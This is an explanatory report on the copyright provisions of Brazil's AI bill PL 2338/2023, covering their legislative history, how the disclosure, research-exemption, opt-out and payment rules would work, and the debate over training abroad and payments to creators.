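# The copyright section of Brazil's AI bill (PL 2338/2023)

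## How did copyright rules get into Brazil's AI bill?

PL 2338/2023 is a Brazilian bill to regulate artificial intelligence across the whole economy. The Senate approved a version of it (the Senate text) on 10 December 2024, and articles 62 to 66 of that version are the copyright section. They cover disclosure of training material, an exemption for non-commercial research, a right to prohibit training, payment for commercial training, and the use of people's image and voice. The bill has been in the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, since March 2025. In July 2026, Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported that the vote would wait until after that year's elections. In late August, PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026) still named the deputy Aguinaldo Ribeiro as rapporteur, the member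 who drafts the report on the bill.

### Brazilian copyright before the bill

Copyright gives the author of a text, song, film or image control over its use. Related rights give performers, record producers and broadcasters similar control over their performances, recordings and broadcasts, so a composer, a singer and a label can have separate claims to one recorded song. Publishers and labels often acquire the economic rights. The Senate text gives its new powers to the rightsholder (*titular*), who may not be the person who made the work.

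Law 9.610 of 1998, the Copyright Law, governs both kinds of right. Article 29 requires the author's prior and express authorisation for any use of a work, including reproduction, inclusion in a database and storage on a computer. Training an AI model usually begins with such uses. The developer copies a large body of content and runs software over it to extract patterns, a process known as text and data mining (TDM). TDM also has uses outside AI training, such as when a biologist has a program search thousands of papers for mentions of one protein.

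A developer without permission therefore needs an exception. Articles 46 to 48 of the Copyright Law list specific exceptions, such as quotation for study or criticism and private copies of short extracts, but no general exception for TDM. Brazil also lacks fair use, the open-ended American defence under which a court weighs the purpose and market effect of an unlicensed use. Souza and Schirru (2024) noted in *Regulating AI and Copyright in Brazil* that most Latin American countries lack a general exception for research or TDM.

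In 2011 the Superior Court of Justice treated the list of exceptions as examples rather than a complete list, and excused a religious event from paying for music. The event was non-profit and free to enter, so the ruling gives little support to a company that copies millions of works to sell a product.

The court relied on the three-step test, a rule found in the Berne Convention and in the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property. Under the test, an exception must cover only special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work, and must not unreasonably harm the rightsholder's interests. The test also limits Congress, which may write a TDM exception into Brazilian law only if it meets all three conditions. For commercial training, the second condition is probably the hardest to meet. If rightsholders can already sell licences for training data, allowing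 free training cuts into a market that they normally exploit. The conflict is harder to show where no such market exists or is likely to develop.

### A permission, to begin with

The first copyright provisions in Brazil's AI bills would have loosened these rules. According to Souza and Schirru, they date from 2020 and focused on text and data mining (TDM). In 2022 the Senate set up a Commission of Jurists to prepare a full AI law. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Court of Justice, and the law professor Laura Schertel Mendes led the commission. Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, introduced its work as a bill under his own name. Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*, the official record of the bill's passage, gives the filing date as 3 May 2023.

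Article 42 of Pacheco's bill was the only one on copyright. It allowed research organisations, journalism organisations, museums, archives and libraries to make automated use of works for text and data mining without infringing copyright, on conditions that borrowed heavily from the three-step test. A further paragraph allowed other analytical uses in AI systems, as long as access to the works was legitimate and the activity did not communicate them to the public. The article did not exclude commercial purposes as such. It did not require disclosure or payment, or let rightsholders opt out.

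In August 2023 the Senate sent the bill and several older ones to a temporary committee on AI chaired by Carlos Viana. Senator Eduardo Gomes became its rapporteur on 23 August. In October and on 1 November, the committee held hearings about health, universities, elections, cybercrime, industry and models of regulation. Based on the topics that Senado Federal lists, none of these hearings was about copyright.

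### The creative sector's campaign

On 8 April 2024, a group of creative-sector and professional bodies wrote to the senators. The signatories listed in Federal Senate records include the bar association (OAB), the broadcasters' association ABERT, the newspapers' association ANJ, the record industry's Pro-Música Brasil, the royalty collector ECAD and several authors' societies, including the União Brasileira de Compositores (UBC). They wanted rightsholders to be able to consent to AI training in advance, control it through transparency and receive payment for it. They saw no room for new copyright exceptions, but asked that any exception the Senate did write satisfy the three-step test and exclude commercial training. They also asked for a rule denying intellectual property protection to AI output, for strict liability of developers (liability without proof of fault), and for the burden of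 proof to fall on developers.

At about the same time, from April 2024, the drafts went beyond text and data mining to cover transparency, opt-out and remuneration, according to Souza and Schirru. The timing suggests that the letter was an influence, though hardly the only one. In March, the European Parliament had approved the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and many countries were debating the same questions.

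Gomes delivered a formal report on 7 June and a revised one on 18 June. The committee then agreed to hold more hearings, including one on 3 July whose official topic was the governance of AI systems. The speakers included the singers and composers Marisa Monte and Roberto Frejat, the heads of a children's writers' association and a dubbing association, and a government-relations manager from Google Brasil. Gomes read out his next draft on 4 July.

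That July draft already had most of the final structure. According to Souza and Schirru of the Brazilian Copyright Institute, article 60 covered information about protected works used in training, article 61 TDM for research, article 62 the opt-out, article 64 remuneration, and article 66 image and voice. They made criticisms that neither the artists nor the technology companies were pressing. The draft did not separate authors and performers from the intermediaries who often hold their economic rights, so Souza and Schirru doubted that much of the money would reach creators. It also put ordinary research and the building of AI systems under the same conditions. Because the draft required lawful access for TDM, they argued, researchers would in practice need licences even for work unrelated to building AI.

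The campaign grew in the second half of the year. Monte called publicly for clear copyright rules, and audiovisual workers organised under the name "Responsible AI Front". By the time the committee voted, Senator Randolfe Rodrigues could present a letter backing the rapporteur's text with the names of Milton Nascimento, Gilberto Gil, Caetano Veloso, Chico Buarque, Fernanda Torres and dozens of others. Rodrigues tied their cause to article 5 of the Constitution, which protects authors' rights. Senator Humberto Costa argued on economic grounds that information is to AI what iron is to metalworking, and that a firm should not take its raw material without paying the people who produced it. The analogy is imperfect, since copying a song does not use it up, but it is persuasive about who bears the cost of production.

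### Industry's requests and amendment 161

Industry also lobbied hard, but much of its effort went into other parts of the bill. Zanatta and Rielli (2024), in *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil*, traced the draft of 28 November to requests from the National Confederation of Industry (CNI). Their organisation, Data Privacy Brasil, had contributed to the jurists' work and wanted the bill passed. In that draft, Gomes removed protections for workers, including provisions on mass layoffs and on workers' participation in impact reports. In the final committee text, he also took the systems behind internet applications off the list of high-risk AI and made the preliminary risk assessment recommended rather than mandatory.

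Senator Mecias de Jesus made the most direct challenge to the copyright section on 2 December. His amendment 161 (*Emenda Nº* 161) would have rewritten articles 62 to 64 and deleted article 65, which dealt with payment. It would have replaced the duty of disclosure in article 62 with permission for a developer to use protected works if it had accessed them lawfully, if its main aim was not to reproduce or display them, and if it shared copies only to verify results or for collaborative research. The condition on sharing copies follows section 244 of Singapore's Copyright Act 2021 almost word for word.

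Article 63 would have allowed anyone, including companies, to carry out text and data mining (TDM) for the "research or development" of AI systems, provided that they kept their copies secure and only for as long as they needed them. Article 64 would have let rightsholders reserve their works, but only in a machine-readable form and not against scientific research. Developers would have needed authorisation to mine validly reserved works, unless another exception applied. The European Union has had much the same arrangement since its 2019 copyright directive.

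Jesus gave two practical reasons. The first was that training uses so much material that a developer can hardly identify each work. The second was that a duty to pay for analysing any content might make Brazilian Portuguese material unusable, partly because of the cost and partly because Brazil has no consolidated public database of who owns what. He pointed to Japan and Singapore as countries that had chosen flexible rules. The missing database is a difficulty for any payment scheme, but it is a weaker reason for abolishing payment altogether, because the law could have provided for collective licensing or a register.

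Amendment 161 would have brought the bill closer to Pacheco's original, which also left room for commercial text and data mining. It would have added an opt-out that the original lacked.

### The votes of December 2024

On 5 December, Gomes told the committee that he had accepted one of the latest copyright amendments in full (number 191, from Senator Efraim Filho), accepted seven in part, and rejected four, including number 161 (Senado Federal, *Ata da 24ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial*, 2024). He described the resulting changes only in general terms, saying they balanced the affected sectors better and avoided "undue restrictions" on copyright and related rights.

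One of the seven came from Senator Marcos Rogério. Zanatta and Rielli report that he had proposed taking copyright out of the bill and that Gomes refused, but the minutes list his amendment 151 as partly accepted. The section stayed in, and Rogério told the committee that he had not insisted. He said he favoured correcting the violation of creators' rights but objected to doing it in the AI bill. Courts settle conflicts between statutes partly by preferring the newer law and partly by preferring the more specific one, and these two principles could conflict here because the AI law would be newer and the Copyright Law more specialised. He proposed an urgent separate bill to amend the Copyright Law, which Congress could pass alongside the AI bill.

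The worry is serious, because Article 29 requires permission before use, while a right to prohibit seems to imply that use is allowed until someone objects. A judge would have to reconcile the two. But Rogério's solution would have left creators relying on a bill that did not yet exist.

The committee approved the report by symbolic vote, a procedure without a roll call, and asked for urgent treatment on the floor. Five days later the full Senate adopted the committee's text with a wording change in article 44, outside the copyright section. The party leaders had withdrawn every request for a separate vote on a particular passage, so the floor debate on copyright that Rogério had predicted produced no change. Senators Cleitinho, Eduardo Girão, Hamilton Mourão and Magno Malta registered their opposition to the bill.

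Artists had come to Brasília for the occasion. Brasil de Fato named the singers Otto, Paula Fernandes and Marina Sena, the actor Paulo Betti and the producer Paula Lavigne, who leads the artists' lobby group Procure Saber. *Creators Celebrate Brazil's Senate Approval of AI Bill* (2024), from CISAC, the international confederation of authors' societies, reports that Procure Saber and a UBC delegation met Pacheco, Gomes and Rodrigues that day. CISAC represents the winning side, so its account of the artists' influence deserves some caution, but Gomes had thanked the artists in committee for taking part in the debate.

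Of the demands in its April 2024 letter, the creative sector obtained payment for commercial training and a milder form of disclosure, a published summary that respects trade secrets. It also kept the TDM exemption limited to non-commercial work by research and educational institutions, museums, public archives and libraries. Journalism organisations, which Pacheco's bill had included, are no longer on that list, although Brasil de Fato still counted journalism among the permitted uses. The sector's first demand was prior consent, but it obtained only the right to prohibit use. Articles 62 to 66 contain no rule on the status of AI output, strict liability or the burden of proof.

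Industry's gains were mostly outside the copyright section. When Gomes presented his final text, he thanked the banking federation Febraban and the São Paulo industry federation Fiesp for their support, and said that CNI had indicated agreement with it. This backing may help to explain why the copyright rules survived. Banks and manufacturers mainly use AI, and by December they had won lighter duties for users, while the companies that build the models would pay for training data. The Senate text does not make the distinction between creators and intermediaries that Souza and Schirru requested, and still directs payment to the rightsholder.

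## What would articles 62 to 66 require?

The copyright section puts the duty to disclose on developers and the duty to pay on AI agents, a larger group. National Congress (2024), an English translation of the Senate text, defines a developer as any public or private person or body that builds or commissions an AI system to place it on the market or use it in its own service, even if it gives the system away. AI agents also include distributors, which make a system available to others, and "applicators", which use one in their own name or for their own benefit.

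*Indicação 76/2026* (Gandelman, 2026), a submission to the lawyers' institute IAB, reproduces the five articles as the Senate approved them, although its annex misnumbers the bill as PL 2330. The approved articles differ in several places from the draft Gomes presented in *Complementação de Voto* on 28 November 2024, and some of these late changes affect who would have to pay.

### Disclosure (article 62)

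An AI developer would have to publish, on an easily accessible website, a summary of the content protected by copyright or related rights that it used to develop its systems. Development covers mining, training, retraining, testing, validation and application, so a company that retrains an existing model on novels would have to disclose the novels even if another company did the original training.

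The same definition applies throughout the chapter, so it also determines what a rightsholder can forbid under article 64. "Application" is the least clear of the six stages. If it means running the finished system, a chatbot that looks up a news article to answer a question would be using that article in "development", and the publisher could forbid it. The bill calls an organisation that uses an AI system an "applicator", which supports this reading.

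The summary must respect trade secrets, and a later regulation would settle the details. In November, Gomes had proposed that developers disclose which protected works they used in training, with no exception for trade secrets. The approved article covers more stages of development but requires only information "about" the content. A summary such as "commercially released Brazilian music" might be enough, and a composer could not tell from it whether her songs were in the dataset. Without knowing that, she would find it hard to claim payment or damages, so her ability to do so would depend largely on how much detail the regulation requires.

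Distributors have no duty to disclose. In September 2025 the Ministry of Culture's copyright office suggested to the Chamber that distributors be responsible for the summary if the developer fails to provide it (Secretaria de Direitos Autorais e Intelectuais, *Direitos de autor e direitos conexos no PL 2338/2023*, 2025). This would matter most when the developer is abroad and only the distributor has an office in Brazil.

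### The research exemption (article 63)

Article 63 lets scientific, research and educational organisations, museums, public archives and libraries use protected content in text and data mining for the research and development of AI systems without infringing copyright. Some press accounts wrongly add journalism to this list, possibly because Gomes included it in the November draft. That draft also listed "archives" rather than "public archives", so the later wording excludes private archives as well.

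An exempt institution must have lawful access to the content and no commercial purpose. It may use only as much as its aim requires, without harming rightsholders' economic interests or competing with the normal exploitation of the works. These conditions resemble the three-step test, but the harm condition is stricter. The November draft, like the test, ruled out only "unjustified" harm. The approved article omits that qualifier, so a publisher could argue that the loss of any licence fee defeats the exemption.

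The institution must store its copies securely and may keep them only as long as it needs them to do the work or check the results. It may not display or disseminate the works it used. Taken literally, this would stop a museum from exhibiting a painting after training a model on a photograph of it. A court would more likely apply the ban only to the training copies.

An institution loses the exemption if a for-profit supplier of AI systems controls it, has a link or affiliation with it, or shares ownership with it. There is no minimum stake. The Secretaria de Direitos Autorais e Intelectuais describes this as a clause against "data laundering", which means using a research body's exemption to obtain training material for a commercial product. It wants the Chamber to strengthen the clause. It is unclear whether a research grant or free computing time would count as a link.

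*Approval of the Artificial Intelligence bill by the Brazilian Senate* (2024), a note by the law firm Dannemann Siemsen, describes the exclusion as covering research institutions with links to any for-profit organisation. This is broader than the approved wording, under which the organisation must also supply AI systems. A university with ties to a drug company that supplies no AI systems could therefore keep its exemption.

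A separate paragraph extends the exemption to any public or private body that mines data for AI systems meant to combat copyright infringement. A record label, for example, could rely on the exemption to train a tool that finds pirated songs online. But the paragraph refers to the opening of article 63, which introduces the conditions, including the ban on commercial purposes, so it is unclear whether a company could sell such a tool.

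### The right to prohibit (article 64)

For uses outside article 63, a rightsholder may forbid the use of its content to develop AI systems without giving a reason. The right has no reciprocity condition, so it extends to foreigners even if Brazilians are paid nothing for AI training in their countries.

Article 64 also covers prohibitions made after training, when the developer may already have copied the work and built a model with it. A late prohibition does not release the AI agent from liability for material damages, such as lost income, or for moral damages, the Brazilian term for non-financial harm. But the article leaves the terms of that liability to existing legislation, so the rightsholder would still have to establish a claim under the Copyright Law or the Civil Code. It also does not require the developer to retrain the model without the work.

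### Payment (article 65)

An AI agent that uses protected content in mining, training or development must pay the rightsholders. Rightsholders may negotiate directly, negotiate collectively through the associations that the Copyright Law recognises, or allow the use for free. Those who choose direct negotiation can begin without waiting for further regulation.

The article sets no tariff. The amount must be reasonable and proportionate, and must reflect factors such as the size of the AI agent and the competitive effect of the system's output on the original works. By these criteria, a start-up should pay less than a large company for the same songs, and a music generator should pay more than a program that only identifies songs, because the generator's output can compete with the originals. In November, Gomes had listed further factors, including the system's complexity and how heavily it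 uses the content, and had allowed start-ups to pay later. The approved text drops the right to defer payment, but the extra factors could still count because its list is only illustrative.

Article 65 protects freedom of contract within Civil Code limits such as good faith and remedies against grossly unfair bargains. It also cites the Copyright Law's rule that copyright contracts are interpreted narrowly. A label whose old recording contract never mentions AI would therefore struggle to argue that the singer had agreed to AI training.

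Rightsholders domiciled in Brazil are eligible for payment, whatever their nationality. Under article 65's reciprocity rule, those domiciled elsewhere can charge only if their country gives Brazilians equivalent protection. The protection must be equivalent to article 65 itself, so the other country would probably need a comparable right to payment for AI training, not just ordinary copyright. The bill does not name an authority to decide which countries qualify.

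The reciprocity rule builds on article 2 of the Copyright Law (Presidência da República, *Lei nº 9.610, de 19 de fevereiro de 1998*, 1998). That article gives foreigners living abroad the protection of the treaties in force in Brazil, and also contains a paragraph on reciprocity. Article 65 of the bill cites only that paragraph.

It is unclear whether Brazilians who live abroad would qualify automatically. The Portuguese phrase "nacionais ou estrangeiros domiciliados no Brasil" could mean all Brazilians plus foreigners living in Brazil, or only people living in Brazil. A Brazilian composer living in Lisbon would qualify automatically under the first reading, but under the second, eligibility would depend on Portuguese law.

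### Image and voice (article 66)

When AI systems use images, audio, voices or video that depict or identify a person, the use would have to respect personality rights under the Civil Code and other relevant law. The article would apply to everyone, including a private citizen whose face appears in a training photograph and a singer with a famous voice.

Article 66 adds little to existing law. The Civil Code already lets people stop uses of their image that damage their honour or serve commercial purposes, and the Copyright Law extends performers' protection to their voice and image in their performances. Article 66 has no payment rule of its own. For voices and images connected with copyright, the Secretaria de Direitos Autorais e Intelectuais proposed adding a ban on transferring the rights outright, a maximum length for licences, and a new payment for the use of a digital replica.

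The article has no special rule for the dead either. The Senate archived a separate bill on AI images and recordings of dead people, PL 3592/2023, when it approved PL 2338/2023, according to Senado Federal. Families would have to rely on the Civil Code, which lets a spouse, ancestors or descendants defend a dead person's image.

### Penalties and entry into force

Breaking any of these rules could bring administrative penalties as well as a lawsuit. Dannemann Siemsen and CISAC both put the maximum fine in the Senate text at R$50 million or 2% of revenue, which are equal when revenue is R$2.5 billion. In article 50 of the November draft, the percentage applies to the whole corporate group's revenue in Brazil, excluding taxes, and the R$50 million limit applies to each infringement. The draft does not specify whether unlawful training on 10,000 songs counts as one infringement or 10,000.

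The draft's other penalties include a warning, publication of the infringement, suspension of the AI system, and a ban on processing particular databases. Suspension could cost a large developer far more than the fine. Public bodies would face the other penalties but no fine. A company that paid a fine would still owe full compensation to anyone it had harmed.

According to CISAC, most of the Senate text would take effect 730 days after publication as law, and the copyright rules after 180 days. The November draft has the same two periods, but makes article 62 effective immediately and delays the penalties until day 730. On that timetable, rightsholders would have to rely on the courts to enforce the right to prohibit and the duty to pay during the first 550 days after those rules take effect.

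### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Three organisations each train a music model on the same 10,000 recordings and release it to the public. For simplicity, each recording has one rightsholder. 5,000 of the rightsholders live in Brazil, 3,000 in Country A, which meets the reciprocity rule, and 2,000 in Country B, which does not.

| Organisation | Must it disclose? | Who may refuse? | Who receives payment? |
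|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial developer | Yes, for all 10,000 recordings | All 10,000 holders | 8,000 holders: 5,000 in Brazil and 3,000 in Country A |
| Public university that meets the article 63 conditions | Yes, for all 10,000 recordings | Nobody | Probably nobody, but 8,000 holders if article 65 covers exempt uses |
| University laboratory part-owned by an AI company | Yes, for all 10,000 recordings | All 10,000 holders | 8,000 holders, unless a court limits article 65 to commercial uses |

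The university must disclose because article 62 makes no exception for research bodies, and because an organisation that releases a model for free is still a developer. The laboratory's ownership disqualifies it from the exemption, even if its project has no commercial purpose. The laboratory's small size could reduce the price but would not remove the duty to pay.

Suppose 1,000 holders refuse before the commercial developer begins: 500 in Brazil, 300 in Country A and 200 in Country B. The developer must leave out their recordings. It then trains on the other 9,000 and pays 7,200 holders a total of R$144,000, at an invented price of R$20 per recording. If the same 1,000 holders object only after training, the developer has used all 10,000 recordings. It owes R$160,000 to 8,000 holders, and the 1,000 who objected may also seek damages.

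The holders in Country B can refuse to let their recordings be used but cannot charge for the use, so they have good reason to refuse unless they are happy to let others use the recordings for free.

### What the wording leaves open

**How to give notice of a prohibition.** Article 64 does not specify whether a rightsholder should write to each developer, add a machine-readable notice to a website or enter the work in a register. A developer may never see a notice on a musician's own website if it copies her songs from sites she does not control. Senator Mecias de Jesus, in *Emenda (ao PL 2338/2023)*, proposed that holders be able to exercise the right easily, for each work and by automated means, but the approved article does not include this. It also omits the November draft's reference to a regulation on how to exercise the right, though the government could still issue one under its general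 power to implement laws. The Secretaria de Direitos Autorais e Intelectuais has suggested encouraging a database of rightsholders and their opt-outs.

Article 64 does not settle whether developers would still need prior authorisation under the Copyright Law, given the new right to prohibit use. If authorisation is always necessary, the new right seems to add very little. The law firm BMA reads the bill as requiring payment for commercial use even where the holder has not authorised it, which it considers a different logic from the Copyright Law's. Dannemann Siemsen takes the opposite view, that training by a private company would infringe copyright and that authors could ask a court to stop it at once.

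*AI Regulation, Copyright, and Data Mining* (2026) also raises the possibility that the bill creates new "AI usage rights" separate from the right of reproduction. A developer might then need permission to copy a work under the Copyright Law and also have to comply with the AI law. The paper attributes part of the confusion to placing TDM exceptions in an AI law but not in the copyright statute.

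The wording better supports the view that authorisation is still necessary. None of the five articles amends the Copyright Law's rule. Article 63 declares that certain uses are not infringements, which would be unnecessary if training were generally free until someone objected. Article 64 preserves claims for damages when the objection comes late, and article 65 refers to "direct authorisation". But the matter is not settled, because the Senate did not include a sentence preserving the need for authorisation.

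**It is unclear whether exempt institutions must pay.** Article 65 applies to any AI agent that uses protected content. It has no exception for article 63 and does not contain the word "commercial". The November draft restricted payment to systems made commercially available and excluded permitted uses, although it cited the wrong article numbers. The final drafters corrected a similar mistake in article 64 but removed this clause. They may have thought it unnecessary or wanted a broader duty to pay.

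A university would probably win this argument, because an exemption that still required payment would be of little use to it. The laboratory in the example has a weaker case because article 63 does not cover it. It could avoid payment only if a court read a commercial limit into article 65, as BMA appears to do.

Article 1 excludes AI systems in research, testing and development from the whole law until they reach the market or enter service, although the Copyright Law still applies to them. *Projeto de Lei sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil*, a summary for the Chamber's special committee, also lists research and tests before launch among the exclusions. Since developers train a model before releasing it, a strict reading would leave articles 62 to 65 with little to regulate. It is more workable to read the law as covering that earlier training once the model is released.

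Even so, a company that trained a model and never put it into service could avoid article 65, though it would still need permission under the Copyright Law. The exclusion could also harm researchers. If a university trains a model purely for study and never releases it, the AI law does not apply, including the exemption in article 63. The university would then need permission for a non-commercial project, even though it would not need permission if it released the model for free.

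Articles 62 to 66 have no rule for models trained before they take effect. Brazil's Constitution protects acquired rights against new laws, so a developer could resist paying under article 65 for training it had already finished. New training on protected works would fall under the law, even if the developer began with an old model. It is less clear whether the law would cover continued use of an unchanged old model. The bill counts "application" as development, but a rightsholder would still have to show that running the model uses the protected work, which may depend on whether the model can reproduce it.

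Older training could still lead to claims under the Copyright Law. The Secretaria de Direitos Autorais e Intelectuais estimates that training without authorisation already involves six or more violations of that law for each work. A developer that owed nothing under article 65 for a model trained in 2024 could therefore still be sued over the copies it made that year.

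## Would the rules pay creators without driving AI development abroad?

A company can train a model in one country and sell it in another, so critics of article 65 argue that a duty to pay for training would push training out of Brazil. Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2026), the transcript of a hearing on 3 August 2026 at Congress's advisory council on the media, contains a full version of this argument and the government's answer.

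### Training abroad

Sérgio Branco, co-founder of the research institute ITS Rio, argued that companies would train where training is free and sell the finished models in Brazil, which would then have neither the payments nor its own AI industry. He cited article 5(2) of the Berne Convention, under which the extent of an author's protection depends on the law of the country "where protection is claimed". If a company copies a Brazilian novel onto servers in the United States, he said, the novelist must challenge the copying there, and if American law permits it she receives nothing. Luca Schirru, a copyright specialist at the federal research institute Ibict, agreed that Brazil would end up charging only those who train in Brazil.

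How much a company would gain by moving abroad depends on the rules elsewhere. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the European rule, and *Limitations of current copyright frameworks for large language models* describes the Japanese one.

| Place | Default rule for commercial training | Recent position |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Free on lawfully accessed works, unless the holder has reserved them in machine-readable form | Rule still in force in October 2026; Munich courts ruled against OpenAI in November 2025 and Suno in July 2026 |
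| Japan | Free if the purpose is data analysis and not enjoyment of the work, with an exception for unreasonable harm to the holder | No general opt-out or duty to pay |
| United States | No fixed rule; courts decide case by case whether training is fair use | Two rulings for developers in June 2025; *New York Times* v. OpenAI undecided in August 2026 |
| Brazil (Senate text) | Payment due, and the holder may forbid the use | Not in force |

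The American rulings give AI developers only limited permission to train on copyrighted works. In Bartz v. Anthropic, a federal judge in California held that training on lawfully bought books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated ones was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the piracy claims. Two days after the Bartz ruling, in Kadrey v. Meta, another judge ruled for Meta because the plaintiffs had not proved harm to the market for their books, and suggested that better evidence could change the result. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) counted about 50 pending American lawsuits. Branco thinks it unlikely, partly for geopolitical reasons, that the United States will ultimately reject fair use for lawfully accessible works.

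Europe also limits how AI developers can use copyrighted works. In its ruling against OpenAI, a Munich court treated song lyrics that a model had memorised and reproduced as infringing copies. Marcos Alves de Souza, the Culture Ministry's copyright secretary, said in September 2025 that the EU and Japan were narrowing their copyright exceptions to exclude generative AI, but a year later the EU had not made that change.

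In slides from the Secretaria de Direitos Autorais e Intelectuais, he answered the territorial argument by saying that a foreign company must respect Brazilian law to offer its products in Brazil, wherever it trained them. Brazil can set conditions for products on its own market. Similarly, a recital of the EU's AI Act extends the duty to have a copyright policy to models trained outside the Union. But *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* still lists the reach of that duty as unsettled, and it requires companies to respect opt-outs, not to pay creators.

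The wording of the copyright section supports Branco's side of this argument better. Article 65 requires payment for using works in mining, training or development, and the five articles Gandelman reproduces do not mention acts outside Brazil. A rightsholder could argue that running a foreign model in Brazil is itself "development", but that argument is as uncertain as it is for models trained before the law.

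The government seems to accept that there is a gap. *Impactos na Comunicação Social do PL 2338/2023* (Alves de Souza, 2026) lists the loss of payment for foreign training among the "relevant concerns" about the bill. The government has proposed requiring payment whenever a system is on the Brazilian market, even if all the training took place abroad, which would be unnecessary if the Senate text already clearly required it.

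With that change, the commercial developer in the earlier example would owe R$144,000 whether it trained in São Paulo or Texas, so article 65 would give it no reason to move. It could still avoid payment by keeping the product out of Brazil or by excluding Brazilian works from training. The reciprocity rule makes excluding them more tempting, because the developer would owe nothing for works from countries without an equivalent right. Branco also warned that applying Brazilian law to training abroad might cause problems under international law.

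Brazilian courts have not decided the point. Alvarenga, Schirru and colleagues (2025) described an August 2025 suit against OpenAI as the country's first high-profile case on generative AI and copyright. The newspaper *Folha de S.Paulo* and OpenAI have since settled their case. Alves de Souza called this a kind of confession, since OpenAI could have argued that it mined the articles outside Brazil. That reads too much into the settlement, since a company may settle simply because it costs less than a trial.

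### The cost for small companies

Branco's second objection is that a duty to pay could protect large companies from competition, even though it was meant to charge them. They can afford to license large catalogues, while start-ups and non-profits may not be able to. Article 65 partly addresses this by making the AI agent's size a factor in the price. But even at a lower price, a start-up would still have to find rightsholders and negotiate with them.

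Rocha de Souza (2025), in *Inteligência Artificial e Direitos Autorais*, proposed exempting new companies from payment until they reach a set level of revenue or users. He would also require payment only for generative AI that can replace human creative work. A program that sorts customer complaints is also trained on protected text, but it doesn't affect the market for novels. The Culture Ministry has likewise suggested limiting payment for training to generative AI, so the two sides are closer on this point than the Senate text suggests.

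The government's main answer to the problem of negotiation is collective licensing, in which an association licenses many works at once and divides the money among its members. Marina Pita, of the presidency's communications secretariat, told the council that this would give companies a single point of entry. She found it hard to believe that an industry able to auction targeted advertisements in milliseconds could not work out how to pay authors. Calculating the payments is probably manageable, but identifying who owns each work is harder. For journalism, some of the associations that would collect the money do not exist yet, though Alves de Souza expects the law to lead to their creation.

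Existing deals show that licensing works for large catalogues, which counts against the claim that it is impossible. *O Estado de S. Paulo* has licensed its journalism to OpenAI, and Schirru told the council that most known AI licences involve the written press and are between large publishers and large AI companies. The terms are usually confidential, so these deals give little idea of what a start-up would pay.

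The only large economic estimate in the debate comes from Reglab, a private research centre that advises companies, trade associations and policymakers on media and technology. Its director, Ramos (2025), who is also vice-president for regulatory affairs at the digital advertising association IAB Brasil, told deputies in *IA Generativa e Direitos Autorais* that the bill would drive away data centres and cut Brazil's GDP by R$21.8 billion. His slides give no method, period or funder for the figure. If it is a one-year loss, it is about 0.2% of Brazil's 2024 GDP. The estimate is weak evidence without its assumptions, especially how many companies would stop training on Brazilian data and what they would do instead.

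Ramos also objected that no country requires a licence for each work. Article 65 does not require one either, since it allows collective negotiation.

### Free mining unless the holder objects

According to The Rio Times' *Brazil A.I. Copyright Law Could Deter Investment, Critics Warn*, a coalition that includes the software association ABES and agribusiness groups wants Congress to adopt the European opt-out or drop the copyright rules. The Instituto Millenium, a free-market think tank, set out a version of the opt-out in its 2025 presentation to the Chamber's special committee, *IA Generativa e Direitos Autorais*.

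Like the rejected amendment 161, the institute's proposal would let anyone, including companies, mine works for AI training without reproducing them, unless the author had objected beforehand in machine-readable form. The best-known form of notice is robots.txt, a file in which a website lists the pages that automated visitors should not collect. A developer's crawler would check for such a notice before downloading and skip any page it covered. The proposal would also encourage voluntary deals instead of requiring payment, and limit disclosure to the names of the databases used.

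Both this proposal and article 64 of the Senate text let copyright holders refuse the use of their work. If a holder does nothing, the Senate text entitles them to payment, while the institute's proposal lets the developer use the work for free. Most authors will never configure a website for crawlers, so the default would decide most cases.

The institute argues that a machine "learns" from works and does not copy them. This is a weak description of Brazilian law, because training normally begins with copying. Branco, who opposes much of article 65, agreed that nothing in the current Copyright Law authorises training without permission. Congress could change the law, but the three-step test would still apply.

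Opting out also has practical problems. A robots.txt file covers only its own website, not copies posted elsewhere. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* reports that what else counts as a machine-readable reservation of rights in the EU is still unsettled. Alves de Souza said that European publishers who opted out had also dropped out of search rankings, which would hurt any site that depends on search traffic.

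Article 64 does not set out how rights holders can tell a developer about a prohibition. A machine-readable notice is still a good way to do so, and using one does not require making free mining the default. The government's own proposals keep payment, oblige providers to offer technical means of opting out, and forbid them to retaliate against rights holders who opt out.

### Who would receive the money?

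Even if companies pay, article 65 directs the money to rightsholders, who may not be the creators. Branco pointed out that an author who has sold the economic rights to a work could lose twice, first when the new owner licenses it for training and again when the resulting system competes for the author's next job. Rocha de Souza expects large technology companies and catalogue owners to make their deals abroad, as they did with music streaming.

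Pita replied that the companies' income comes from artists' work, so if the companies do well, that work gains value and artists benefit. The higher value may help a singer negotiating a new contract, but it does little for one who signed away her recordings twenty years ago.

The government's proposed amendments would give individual creators a right to payment that they could neither waive nor transfer, and collective associations would have to manage it. Caio Loures, a member of the council, asked whether such a right could coexist with film contracts, in which the law presumes that rights pass to the producer. Branco thought it could for existing works, because the right would be new and earlier contracts would not have transferred it.

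The payments may still be small. Schirru, in *Contribuições da EGEDA Brasil para o PL 2338/2023*, warned that payment proportional to each work's share of a dataset could be negligible. At the invented price of R$20 per recording used in the earlier example, a musician who owned 50 recordings would get R$1,000 from one developer. Pita more or less conceded the point, but said that existing copyright does not support a musician with one song either.

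Payment for old works would not replace lost commissions. Alves de Souza said creators would at least have income from the past use of their work, but a new illustrator has no work in the training dataset.

Schirru would prefer to address this wider loss with a levy. A large company would owe a federal contribution, known as a Cide, for bringing to market a commercial generative system that can substitute for human work. In *Audiência Pública*, he proposed setting a progressive rate and dividing the proceeds among public AI research, culture and a basic income for creative workers. Because the charge depends on selling the system, it would apply wherever the company trained it. It would also cover models built by distillation, in which one model learns from another's output and the link to any particular human work disappears.

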